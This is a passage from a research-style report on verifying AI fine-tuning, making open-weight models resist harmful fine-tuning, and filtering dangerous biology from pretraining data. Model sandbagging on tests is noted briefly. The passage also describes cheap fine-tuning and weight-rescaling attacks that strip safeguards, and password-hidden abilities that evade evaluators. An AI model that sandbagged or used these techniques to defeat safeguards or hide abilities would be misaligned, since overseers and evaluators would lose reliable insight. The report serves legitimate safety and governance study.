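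*VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) both apply this to adapters. Checking a proof is quick, under 0.2 seconds in the second system, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a second paper from the ReplayAudit researchers, compares proving times. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove each training step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 625 steps would take 21 to 43 hours. Verifiable Fine-Tuning takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four large AI chips, but the comparison lists no model size for it.

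Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are designed for fast, approximate arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, whereas many proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers about 256 bits long. The Prover also has to account for every intermediate result. Proving one adapter step for a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

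In late 2026, sampling is therefore the practical choice for routine audits. If the Prover refuses to let anyone else's equipment read the weights, a zero-knowledge proof might be worth a day or two of extra computing for a short run on a moderately sized model.

### A correct process and an acceptable model

Any of these methods would verify an honest record of training a model to help with nerve agents. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the provider has declared from the scope of their work. AFTune would confirm that the company had trained the model on exactly the dangerous examples the customer supplied. Someone still has to decide whether the training plan is acceptable. A zero-knowledge proof that hides the data makes this harder unless it also shows that the data meet an agreed standard.

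Reading the data is not enough either. Harack and colleagues warn that a model might develop dangerous abilities from widely known science alone, and harmless data can accidentally weaken its refusals. They therefore recommend combining a proof of training with an assessment of the plan and other tests of the model.

A Prover can also prove the result of a test without revealing the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the Prover commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the Prover cannot train the model on them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues estimate from measurements of the main components that a proof for one 512-token test takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could use this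 to check how a model responds to dangerous requests, but they warn against treating a certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

A test can also understate a model's abilities. The testers may ask the wrong questions, or the developer may have trained the model to reveal an ability only after a secret phrase. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Even a perfect proof of the test result would not correct these errors.

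A training transcript can help auditors find hidden abilities, which is partly why Choi and colleagues wanted auditors to know the training data. If fine-tuning taught a model to hide an ability, the examples that taught it should be in a complete transcript, and an auditor who recognises them will know what to test for. But if the starting model already had a hidden ability, a transcript of the fine-tuning may not show it. The trusted hash h₀ only identifies the starting weights, so the Verifier would also need a transcript of the original training to find out what the model learned earlier.

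A proof of training also covers only declared runs. The company could make a second, forbidden version without declaring it, so the Verifier still has to account for the chips' working time and watch for copies leaving the site. AFTune can check which version customers are using by recording the calculation behind each answer and repeating part of it later. This slowed the two language models' answers by 4 to 15 per cent.

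### Fine-tuning as a service

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service already have much of the control that these methods require, because their customers never receive the weights. Jin and colleagues cite OpenAI's service for its GPT models, and report that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models with it. They also cite Google's 2025 guide to tuning its Gemini models. Their only source for Anthropic is a 2024 guide to fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku, a small and now old model, through Amazon's cloud. Companies change these services often, and a developer that offers fine-tuning may not offer it for its newest model.

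The company can screen the uploaded data, refuse a job, test the modified model and withdraw it later. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it checked customers' training data with automated moderation tools. The covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 mentioned earlier showed that such screening can fail.

Outsiders depend on the company's account of this screening, so they cannot confirm that the company screened every job, that it applied the same rules to its largest customers and its own staff, or that the model it tested is the one it now runs. To show these things, the company could publish a hash of its starting weights and commit to every dataset it receives. A Verifier could then run an agreed screening program on the data inside protected hardware and check a sample of the training steps. AFTune provides a way to check training steps this way, though its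 largest test used a model with 14 billion weights.

A regulator would also have to change who does the checking. AFTune protects customers from a company that cheats them, so the customer holds the hashes and chooses which blocks to check. If a customer wants a forbidden model and the company is willing to supply it, the audit will satisfy them both. The regulator, or someone it trusts, would need to receive the hashes, inspect the data and choose the blocks.

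## Models trained to resist fine-tuning

An audit of fine-tuning works only while the weights stay on computers that someone can inspect. The second way to control a model is to make changing it too expensive to be worthwhile, so that anyone could be allowed to download it. Researchers have been trying to build such models since at least 2023, but by late 2026 outside testers could still cheaply undo most of the published protections.

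### How much fine-tuning would have to cost

Harack and colleagues want fine-tuning to take about as much computing power as pretraining a similar model. Researchers usually measure resistance in training steps, each of which covers one batch of examples. Batches differ in size, so the computing power per step varies, but a rough conversion is possible. Suppose a developer has pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and each fine-tuning step uses 64 examples of 512 tokens.

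| Fine-tuning steps | Tokens | FLOP | Rent at $2 per H100 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 million | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | $1 |
| 10,000 | 330 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | $22 |
| 6.4 million | 210 billion | 10²² | $14,000 |
| 460 million | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | $1 million |

The last row meets the Oxford standard. The third row is a lower target that might still be useful, because the draft treaty described earlier requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP. However, a patient violator could reach that total on unmonitored chips.

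### SOPHON and image models

An early attempt, *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), came in April 2024 from researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group. They wanted the model to stay about as good at its original task, and they wanted fine-tuning it for a restricted task to take at least as much effort as training a new model for that task from scratch. The second aim is more modest than the Oxford standard, because a small model for a single task takes much less effort to train than a general language model.

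SOPHON alternates between simulated fine-tuning and ordinary training:

1. The computer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the restricted task for 50 steps. It picks the batch size and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) at random.
2. It measures how well the copy did along the way, then adjusts the real model so that the same fine-tuning would have gone worse.
3. It trains the real model on its original task, to repair any damage.

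The computer repeats this cycle 800 times. In mathematical terms, it looks for weights θ that minimise

μ·L_S(θ) − L_A(φ(θ)),

where L_S is the error on the original task, φ(θ) is the model after fine-tuning, L_A is that model's error on the restricted task, and μ sets the balance between the two aims. Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects φ(θ) would be very expensive, so Deng and colleagues used an approximation.

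Deng and colleagues also had to replace the usual measure of error, or loss. For a classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Training normally lowers the loss. When they tried to raise it instead, the corrections grew along with the error, and training often broke down.

A loss of −log(1 − p) worked better, because minimising it also drives p towards zero but the corrections shrink as p gets there. This loss needs labelled examples, so it can block one task, such as guessing a person's race from a photograph, without blocking other uses of the same photographs. A second loss pushes the model to give every answer the same probability. It needs no labels and blocks every classification task on that kind of picture. The third loss is for diffusion models, which generate pictures by estimating and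 removing noise. It pushes the estimate towards zero, so the model leaves the noise in place.

Deng and colleagues tested five designs of classifier, with 10 to 54 million weights, and one diffusion model. In the main test, they trained a classifier on ten easily recognised kinds of photograph and protected it against fine-tuning on a second set of ten kinds, showing animals and vehicles. After 20 training passes through the second set, the unprotected model classified about 85 per cent of its pictures correctly, compared with 63 per cent for a model trained from scratch. The protected model reached at most 15 per cent, when guessing would give 10. Its accuracy on the original task fell only from 99.6 to 96.2 per cent. The diffusion model also resisted fine-tuning on faces, with an error of 0.705 after 20 passes, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

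The protection failed under some of the training settings that Deng and colleagues tried. After 30 more passes, two settings brought the protected classifier to 76 and 79 per cent accuracy, better than training from scratch. They estimated that this took about ten times the effort of training from scratch, which is still little for such a small model. A third setting averaged 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 32 points, so results varied widely between runs, and a violator could repeat the run until one succeeded.

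### TAR and language models

Later in 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) applied a similar idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot model from Meta, using a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Peter Henderson and others had proposed a related method in 2023 for an older kind of language model. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 steps. They excluded anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, since that person could train a model without safeguards.

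In TAR, the developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, for example by training the model to lose its expert knowledge of biological weapons. The developer then trains the model for 750 more rounds to make the safeguard harder to remove. Each round simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. The training also penalises changes in how the model processes harmless text.

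The choice of loss also mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacked model's error, they blocked only the first few steps of each simulated attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better and eventually resisted all 64 steps.

The researchers tested the resulting model with multiple-choice questions on expert weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25 per cent. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with the best of the other methods they tried.

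| Topic | No defence | Best other method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Score on other subjects, before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods, but the model lost an average of 10.6 points on subjects unrelated to weapons. TAR was also much weaker at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary model.

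The figures after attack are averages, and some attacks worked considerably better than others. Tamirisa and colleagues thought future work could easily fix these weak spots, but this proved harder than they expected.

### Keeping part of the training secret

SOPHON and TAR both start from a finished model and restrict chosen subjects. In February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, proposed building in resistance during pretraining, against every kind of fine-tuning. They argued that a developer cannot know in advance what people will do with a published model. Their method has three stages:

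1. The computer trains a new model briefly, for up to 500 steps, and notes which weights receive the strongest corrections. It marks the top 70 per cent. When the marked set has almost stopped changing from one step to the next, the developer fixes it. The resulting map, called a mask, has one entry for each weight.
2. The developer pretrains the model but changes only the marked weights. The other 30 per cent keep their random starting values, although the model still uses them in every calculation.
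3. The developer publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret.

During pretraining, the marked weights adapt to the fixed values of the others. Ordinary fine-tuning of the published model changes both groups and so disturbs values the rest of the model depends on. An authorised user receives the mask and changes only the marked weights. In the experiments, authorised fine-tuning matched or beat unauthorised fine-tuning on every task, though it recovered only part of the performance lost to the protection.

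Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, using a standard set of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Full fine-tuning raised an ordinary TinyLlama's average across the nine reported scores from 38 to 69 per cent. Without the mask, which an unauthorised user would lack, it raised the protected version's average from 42 to 60 per cent, more than half the usual gain.

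They also argue theoretically that if the model's error rises steeply when the unmarked weights change, then a small fine-tuning step of size η that changes them makes the model worse at predicting its original training text, on average by at least cη² for some positive constant c. This describes the damage to the model's old abilities, but does not limit how well the model can learn a new task, which is what a violator would care about.

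The experiment was also very small. TinyLlama was pretrained on about 164 million tokens, which takes around 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the compute in the $6 fine-tuning run from the earlier examples. The results may therefore not carry over to a model pretrained on trillions of tokens.

Another problem is that the developer would have to control copies of the mask instead of copies of the weights. Every authorised user would need the mask, which would be a file of about 9 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. If one of them leaked it, anyone could fine-tune the model as an authorised user does, and the developer could not recall the file.

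### What outside testers found

People who invent a defence usually report better results than outsiders later find. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and concluded that the best defences outsiders had examined withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps. By the conversion above, that many steps cost about a dollar. Even a defence that withstood thousands of steps might delay an attacker by minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

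Testing a defence such as TAR under only one fine-tuning setting can make it look much stronger than it is. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned a TAR-protected model under five settings. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 29 per cent on the biosecurity questions. In four of the settings its score passed 60 per cent, after an average of 66 to 126 steps depending on the setting. In the fifth it was still at 31 per cent after 510 steps.

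*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) aims to make such tests comparable. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had protected in different ways. It tests each model against nine kinds of tampering, two that fine-tune on harmless data and seven that are deliberate attacks.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They measured usefulness with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. They set this limit because a model that loses its refusals can also lose most of its competence,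 and may then be of little practical help to a criminal.

All 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. Llama-3-8B-Instruct without extra protection reached 0.88, and one of the protected versions reached 0.87. TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format.

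Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models. All seven work at the alignment stage, when a developer trains a model to behave safely before release. The defences mostly failed. On two of the models, four defences changed the average harm score after deliberate attacks by at most 0.04. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. Two other defences greatly reduced the Llama models' general ability without making them safe.

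Larger size didn't make the model more resistant either. In a smaller set of tests, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached a harm score of 0.93, higher than the score of the 8-billion-weight version under the same attack.

The defences did better against a weak attack, which ran for at most 64 steps on data that were only 2 per cent harmful. One defence, which Hossain and colleagues had tuned for this attack, lowered one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could be useful to an honest company whose fine-tuning data contain a few bad examples. Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish preventing accidents, where slowing harmful training is worthwhile, from stopping someone determined to succeed.

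TamperBench measured how well refusals survive, and did not evaluate models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. This matters because a model that refuses nothing may still contain little information about nerve agents. The tests of biosecurity knowledge by Rosati and colleagues partly address this, but TAR and the other methods they compared mostly performed poorly on those tests too.

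### Blocking the training signal

Many earlier methods relied on unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving answers on a subject. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) explains that these methods failed because a model that gives no useful answers can still quickly learn to give them. The paper bases a newer method on this explanation.

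In one experiment, researchers took a model with 2 billion weights that had never seen certain facts about 20 invented authors. They applied four unlearning methods to it, then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same authors. A score for how much of the restricted text the model could reproduce rose from 0.03 to 0.26 with one method and from 0.11 to 0.33 with another.

During fine-tuning, corrections pass backwards through the model's layers, which contain many small units that can let a correction through or block it. In common designs, a unit blocks almost all of a correction when its input is far enough below zero. Li and colleagues use this to make a model harder to fine-tune on a forbidden subject. They train a disposable copy on sample material from that subject and see which units respond most. They then train the original model so that forbidden material pushes those units' inputs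 well below zero, while other training preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

The units the copy picked out tended to be the ones that changed most when Li and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on different facts, with a correlation of 0.62. But when they blocked all corrections to the top 10 per cent of those units, the model still gained about three-quarters as much as before. The finished method resisted fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods on two benchmarks. It is too new to have had the kind of independent testing that exposed TAR's weaknesses.

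### Why a Verifier needs a lower bound

A successful $20 attack shows that the cheapest successful attack costs $20 or less, but a thousand failed attacks don't establish a lower bound, because a $20 attack that nobody has tried might still work. A Verifier who wants to rely on resistance therefore needs a good reason to believe that no attack below a certain cost can work.

Li and colleagues give a definition that could be a starting point for such a rule. It specifies a class of attacks and three limits. A model passes if its protection reduces its ordinary usefulness by no more than the first limit, and if no attack in the class can raise its forbidden ability above the second limit while keeping its ordinary usefulness above the third. A regulator could define the class by compute, for example as every fine-tuning run below 10²² FLOP.

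It is hard to verify that "no attack" succeeds, because testers can try only some of the attacks in such a class. Under the last condition, Li and colleagues also exclude attacks that ruin the model's other abilities, reasoning that these may simply have fitted the model to the attacker's own data. But this leaves out attackers who might not care about those other abilities, such as someone who wants help with a nerve agent.

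Theory so far gives only a partial bound. Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much forbidden ability one small training step can add, but an attacker can take thousands of steps, and the model changes after each one. Rosati and colleagues found that no existing method had a theoretical guarantee, and tried to supply one. Their argument starts from the fact that training must take smaller steps where the error changes more sharply. Even with the best method of a standard kind, the number of steps grows with the square root of this sharpness. If a developer makes the error surface 10,000 times sharper, training takes about 100 times as many steps.

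Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, increases the sharpness by rescaling a few of the model's layers and adding others that cancel the effect on its answers. This takes less than 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion weights. They prove that SpecDef slows fine-tuning by someone who isn't trying to defeat it. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo SpecDef, and a broad class of similar methods, at a cost that grows only in proportion to the model's size. For instance, if undoing the protection doubled the size of the model, the $6 fine-tuning run would cost about $12. They conclude that future defences will have to do something other than slow training.

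A Verifier could perhaps accept less than a proof of resistance. Nobody has proved that SHA-256, the hash function behind many of the commitments described earlier, is unbreakable. People trust it because experts have attacked it in public since 2001 without success. They could come to trust a resistant model in a similar way if its developer stated what attack budget it should withstand, set that budget well above the one the rule requires, and paid outsiders to attack the model.

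However, a user can replace a hash function when it starts to look weak, while a published model has to withstand every attack that anyone invents later. The defences tested so far have also failed too quickly to justify this kind of trust. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make harmful changes burdensome enough. They think it is still unclear whether even that is possible.

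Even a proven lower bound would apply only to changing that model. An attacker could instead distil its answers into an ordinary model, which cost about $580 in the earlier example. This would work only for subjects that the protected model did not refuse to discuss. The attacker might also find an unprotected model that was nearly as good. Resistance is therefore most valuable when a model is clearly more capable than every unprotected one, and it becomes less valuable as unprotected models catch up.

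### Chosen subjects or every change

If a model resisted all fine-tuning, a hospital could not train it to write discharge letters in the house style. The hospital would hardly notice if the developer had blocked fine-tuning only on a few dangerous subjects, but Harack and colleagues leave open whether such selective protection is possible.

Experiments have had mixed results in blocking fine-tuning on chosen tasks without making the model worse at others. SOPHON blocked chosen image tasks and made the model only slightly worse at its original one. TAR restricted biosecurity knowledge, but the model also got worse at unrelated subjects. Language models may be harder to protect selectively because so much of their knowledge overlaps. For example, someone designing a vaccine and someone designing a biological weapon both need to know how viruses infect cells.

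Selective protection also requires the developer to name the dangerous subjects in advance and to hold and guard examples of the dangerous material. The protection may still miss a danger nobody foresaw before release. Wang and colleagues' method avoids these problems by making all unauthorised fine-tuning less effective, but it hinders a hospital as much as someone trying to make poison, so the developer must decide who receives the mask that allows effective fine-tuning.

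The better choice depends on the rule. For a ban on adding a named ability, selective protection would be enough if it worked. A duty to keep safeguards in place covers refusals on many subjects, so the developer would have to protect refusal itself, which is where TAR did worst. A duty to report large modifications doesn't require resistance, but strong resistance would help enforce it, because changes that would otherwise take a small modification would take a large one.

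### Faults that users cannot repair

The unfixable hazards that Harack and colleagues warn about would be a serious problem in a model with published weights. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. They contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not roll back in the same way because it is an open-weight model, and which people download more than three million times a month.

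The original developer could keep an unprotected version, repair it and publish a corrected model with new protection. This requires the developer to be still in business and willing to help. Careful users would switch to the corrected model, but the faulty copies would remain in circulation. Users could also add filters or instructions around the faulty model. These additions would help an honest hospital, but anyone who wanted to exploit the fault could remove them.

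Selective protection would reduce the problem, because users could still repair faults on every other subject. Faults on the protected subject would be harder to repair. If a model sometimes explained how to make a poison, a user who wanted to train it to refuse would probably need examples about poisons, and the protection might interfere with learning from them. A developer would have to design the protection to allow training that makes the model more cautious and block training that makes it less cautious, then test both.

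These replies justify accepting the drawback for a model that has passed thorough tests, including worst-case tests before release. They are less convincing for a model that a developer releases in a hurry.

### Abilities that evaluators cannot bring out

The other warning is that evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss, and they lose this method if the model resists fine-tuning. Harack and colleagues point out that a dishonest Prover could hide a forbidden ability behind a password and then make the model resistant, so that the Prover could still use the ability but the Verifier could not find it.

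The Verifier's best response is to test the model before the protection is added. SOPHON, TAR and the method of Li and colleagues all start from an ordinary trained model. The Verifier could ask to fine-tune that model in a neutral data centre to look for hidden abilities. It could then audit the training that added the protection, to confirm that the published model came from the one it had tested. With Wang and colleagues' method, no unprotected version exists, but the Verifier could ask for the mask. If the Prover refused either request, the Verifier would have good reason to reject the model.

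Under this reply, the developer would still have to do some of the work that resistance was supposed to avoid. The unprotected version is an ordinary model, so if it leaked, anyone could fine-tune it for $6 and the protection on the published copies would be pointless. The developer would have to confine it to verified sites or prove that every copy had been deleted. Deleting it would also remove the best means of repairing the published model later.

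## The Deep Ignorance experiment on leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer needs to guard the unprotected version of a model only if that version knows something dangerous. The defences that Hossain and colleagues tested leave most of the knowledge in the weights, so a short fine-tuning run can bring it back. If the developer removes the dangerous texts before pretraining, an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of restoring knowledge it already has. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford measured how much harder this makes the attack.

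### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stand-in for the most dangerous material was published science that is closely related to it but fairly harmless. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens of mostly English text. They trained one model on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of it.

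The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of about 15,000 relevant papers. It accepts any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90 per cent of documents pass at this point.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest. It discards those that it rates as too likely to contain the unwanted biology.

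The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and discarded everything the search had flagged. It removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4 per cent from the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more science. The "weak" filter treated the main part the same way but used both stages on the last part, where it removed 5.0 per cent.

The term search caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly" as well as "coronaviruses", so the strong filter must have removed a good deal of ordinary medical text. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

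Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the data took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83 per cent of the compute used to train one model. But filtering used nearly a fifth as many chip-hours as training. It occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, while training occupied 128 for about five days.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on either test.

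| Model | Multiple choice, without the guessable questions | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores on the second test to near chance and hardly affected their general ability. But the unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 64.6 per cent on the same multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the full test, to save money for the filtering experiments. A model trained on 30 times as much text might infer more of the missing biology from what remains.

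### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains adapters to scramble the model's internal signals when it processes dangerous text. They also tried a version trained against deliberate disturbances of those signals. Before any tampering, both worked about as well as filtering.

The attackers then fine-tuned each model four times on 24,453 papers of the kind the filter had removed, twice changing all the weights and twice training adapters. Each run went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier defences.

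The difference was even clearer with harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats. So a hospital could probably fine-tune a filtered model on its discharge letters without accidentally making it dangerous.

The attack would still cost only about $18 at the rates used earlier, because training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about nine hours on one H100. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. The attack was far below the Oxford standard, since it used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues admit that their figure is "not a very large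 amount", since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can easily run thousands.

O'Brien and colleagues hope that getting the data will be the main obstacle for attackers. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might need rarer expertise. But that figure includes test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, wrote that it was unclear how much the need for data would hold attackers back.

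### Putting the knowledge back

Two later experiments suggest that it isn't much of a bottleneck when the missing material is public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The filtered models were worse at viral proteins but about as good at others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took at most 20 H100-hours, or about $80 at their price of $4 an hour. Fine-tuning smaller models cost less, so the price might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones.

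In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a language model with a billion weights. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the model predicted the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Predicting text is easier than answering expert questions, and part of the gain may be familiarity with how such papers are written. Their method, which also trains the model during pretraining to be bad at medical text, raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to 2.1 million tokens, which an H100 could train on in about half a minute.

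### Information in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of fine-tuning a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, with the help of another language model. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so the researchers suggest combining it with filtering, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the relevant information.

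How much this matters depends on what the user lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. Like a human expert, a model that knows the field might be better at finding the paper and noticing what the paper leaves out. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A rule on fine-tuning wouldn't cover such use.

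Filtering also does little to preserve refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests and much easier to trick with a prompt full of bad examples. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for a willingness to be rude or helpful, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in its data.

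### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow learning

In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the idea that ignorance itself makes a model resistant. Rosati had also led the work on SpecDef. The argument uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For removed data D and weights θ, it is

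I(D; θ) = H(D) − H(D | θ),

where H(D) is the uncertainty about D, and H(D | θ) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the weights. If the filter removes all of D and nothing else in training depends on it, the weights would have been the same whatever D contained. They reveal nothing about it, and the mutual information is zero.

That describes the model at release. The number of updates an attacker needs also depends on how quickly the model learns, which mutual information doesn't measure. Rosati and colleagues give an example of a model with a single weight, a. The model takes an input of +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a. The forbidden ability is to repeat the input. When a = 0, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. The error on any example is ½(a − 1)², so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model then repeats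 every input.

Real models are far more complicated, but they too can lack knowledge of a subject and still be well prepared to learn it. A biologist who has never read about a particular virus will learn about it much faster than a novelist, and filtered models are still trained on plenty of biology.

### Changing how the weights are expressed

Rosati and colleagues also showed that a model's resistance can depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights it uses. Suppose a calculation uses only the product of two weights, q and k. The pair 1 and 1 gives the same product as the pair 8 and ⅛, so the model's answers are identical. But a training step shifts each weight in proportion to the other, which changes the product by an amount proportional to q² + k². That sum is 2 for the first pair and about 64 for the second, so the same step changes the second pair's product about 32 times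 as much. Larger changes can speed up learning, or slow it down if they overshoot.

Language models contain many such pairs, in the part that determines which earlier words matter. Rosati and colleagues rescaled them in the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, which takes one pass over the relevant weights and no extra data or training. They then fine-tuned every version on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates, three times each.

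| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as published | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

As published, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect. After rescaling, it learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered model. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous biology and the rescaling did not change its answers at all before the attack.

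Rosati and colleagues say at one point that the original results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were expressed, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They trained for 293 updates on quiz questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used up to 10,000 on scientific papers. Their quiz included the 405 guessable questions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning test-taking tricks. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one, though with only 100 questions that gap could be chance. Elsewhere, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and say that filtering may still be useful.

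Their main point holds despite these objections. An attacker can rescale a model with almost no effort, so a Verifier who wants to guarantee that an attack takes some minimum effort needs a minimum that holds for the version of the model that can be fine-tuned fastest. Zero mutual information doesn't guarantee such a minimum. Neither O'Brien nor Casper appears to have published an answer by early December 2026. Repeating the original attack on rescaled models, with the scientific papers and the harder tests, would help.

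### Checking the data before release

A Verifier can check the filtering while the developer still holds the only copies of the model. The developer commits to its training data, the Verifier runs an agreed filter over them in protected hardware, and a proof of training shows that the model was trained on those data. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 79,000 H100-hours and cost $157,000. That is less than 2 per cent of the cost of pretraining the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples, and checking only a sample would cost less.

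The October result makes these records more important, because a Verifier can't infer from slow fine-tuning that a developer left the data out. A dishonest Prover could pretrain on everything, train the model not to reveal the dangerous information, rescale the weights to slow fine-tuning, and present it as a filtered model.

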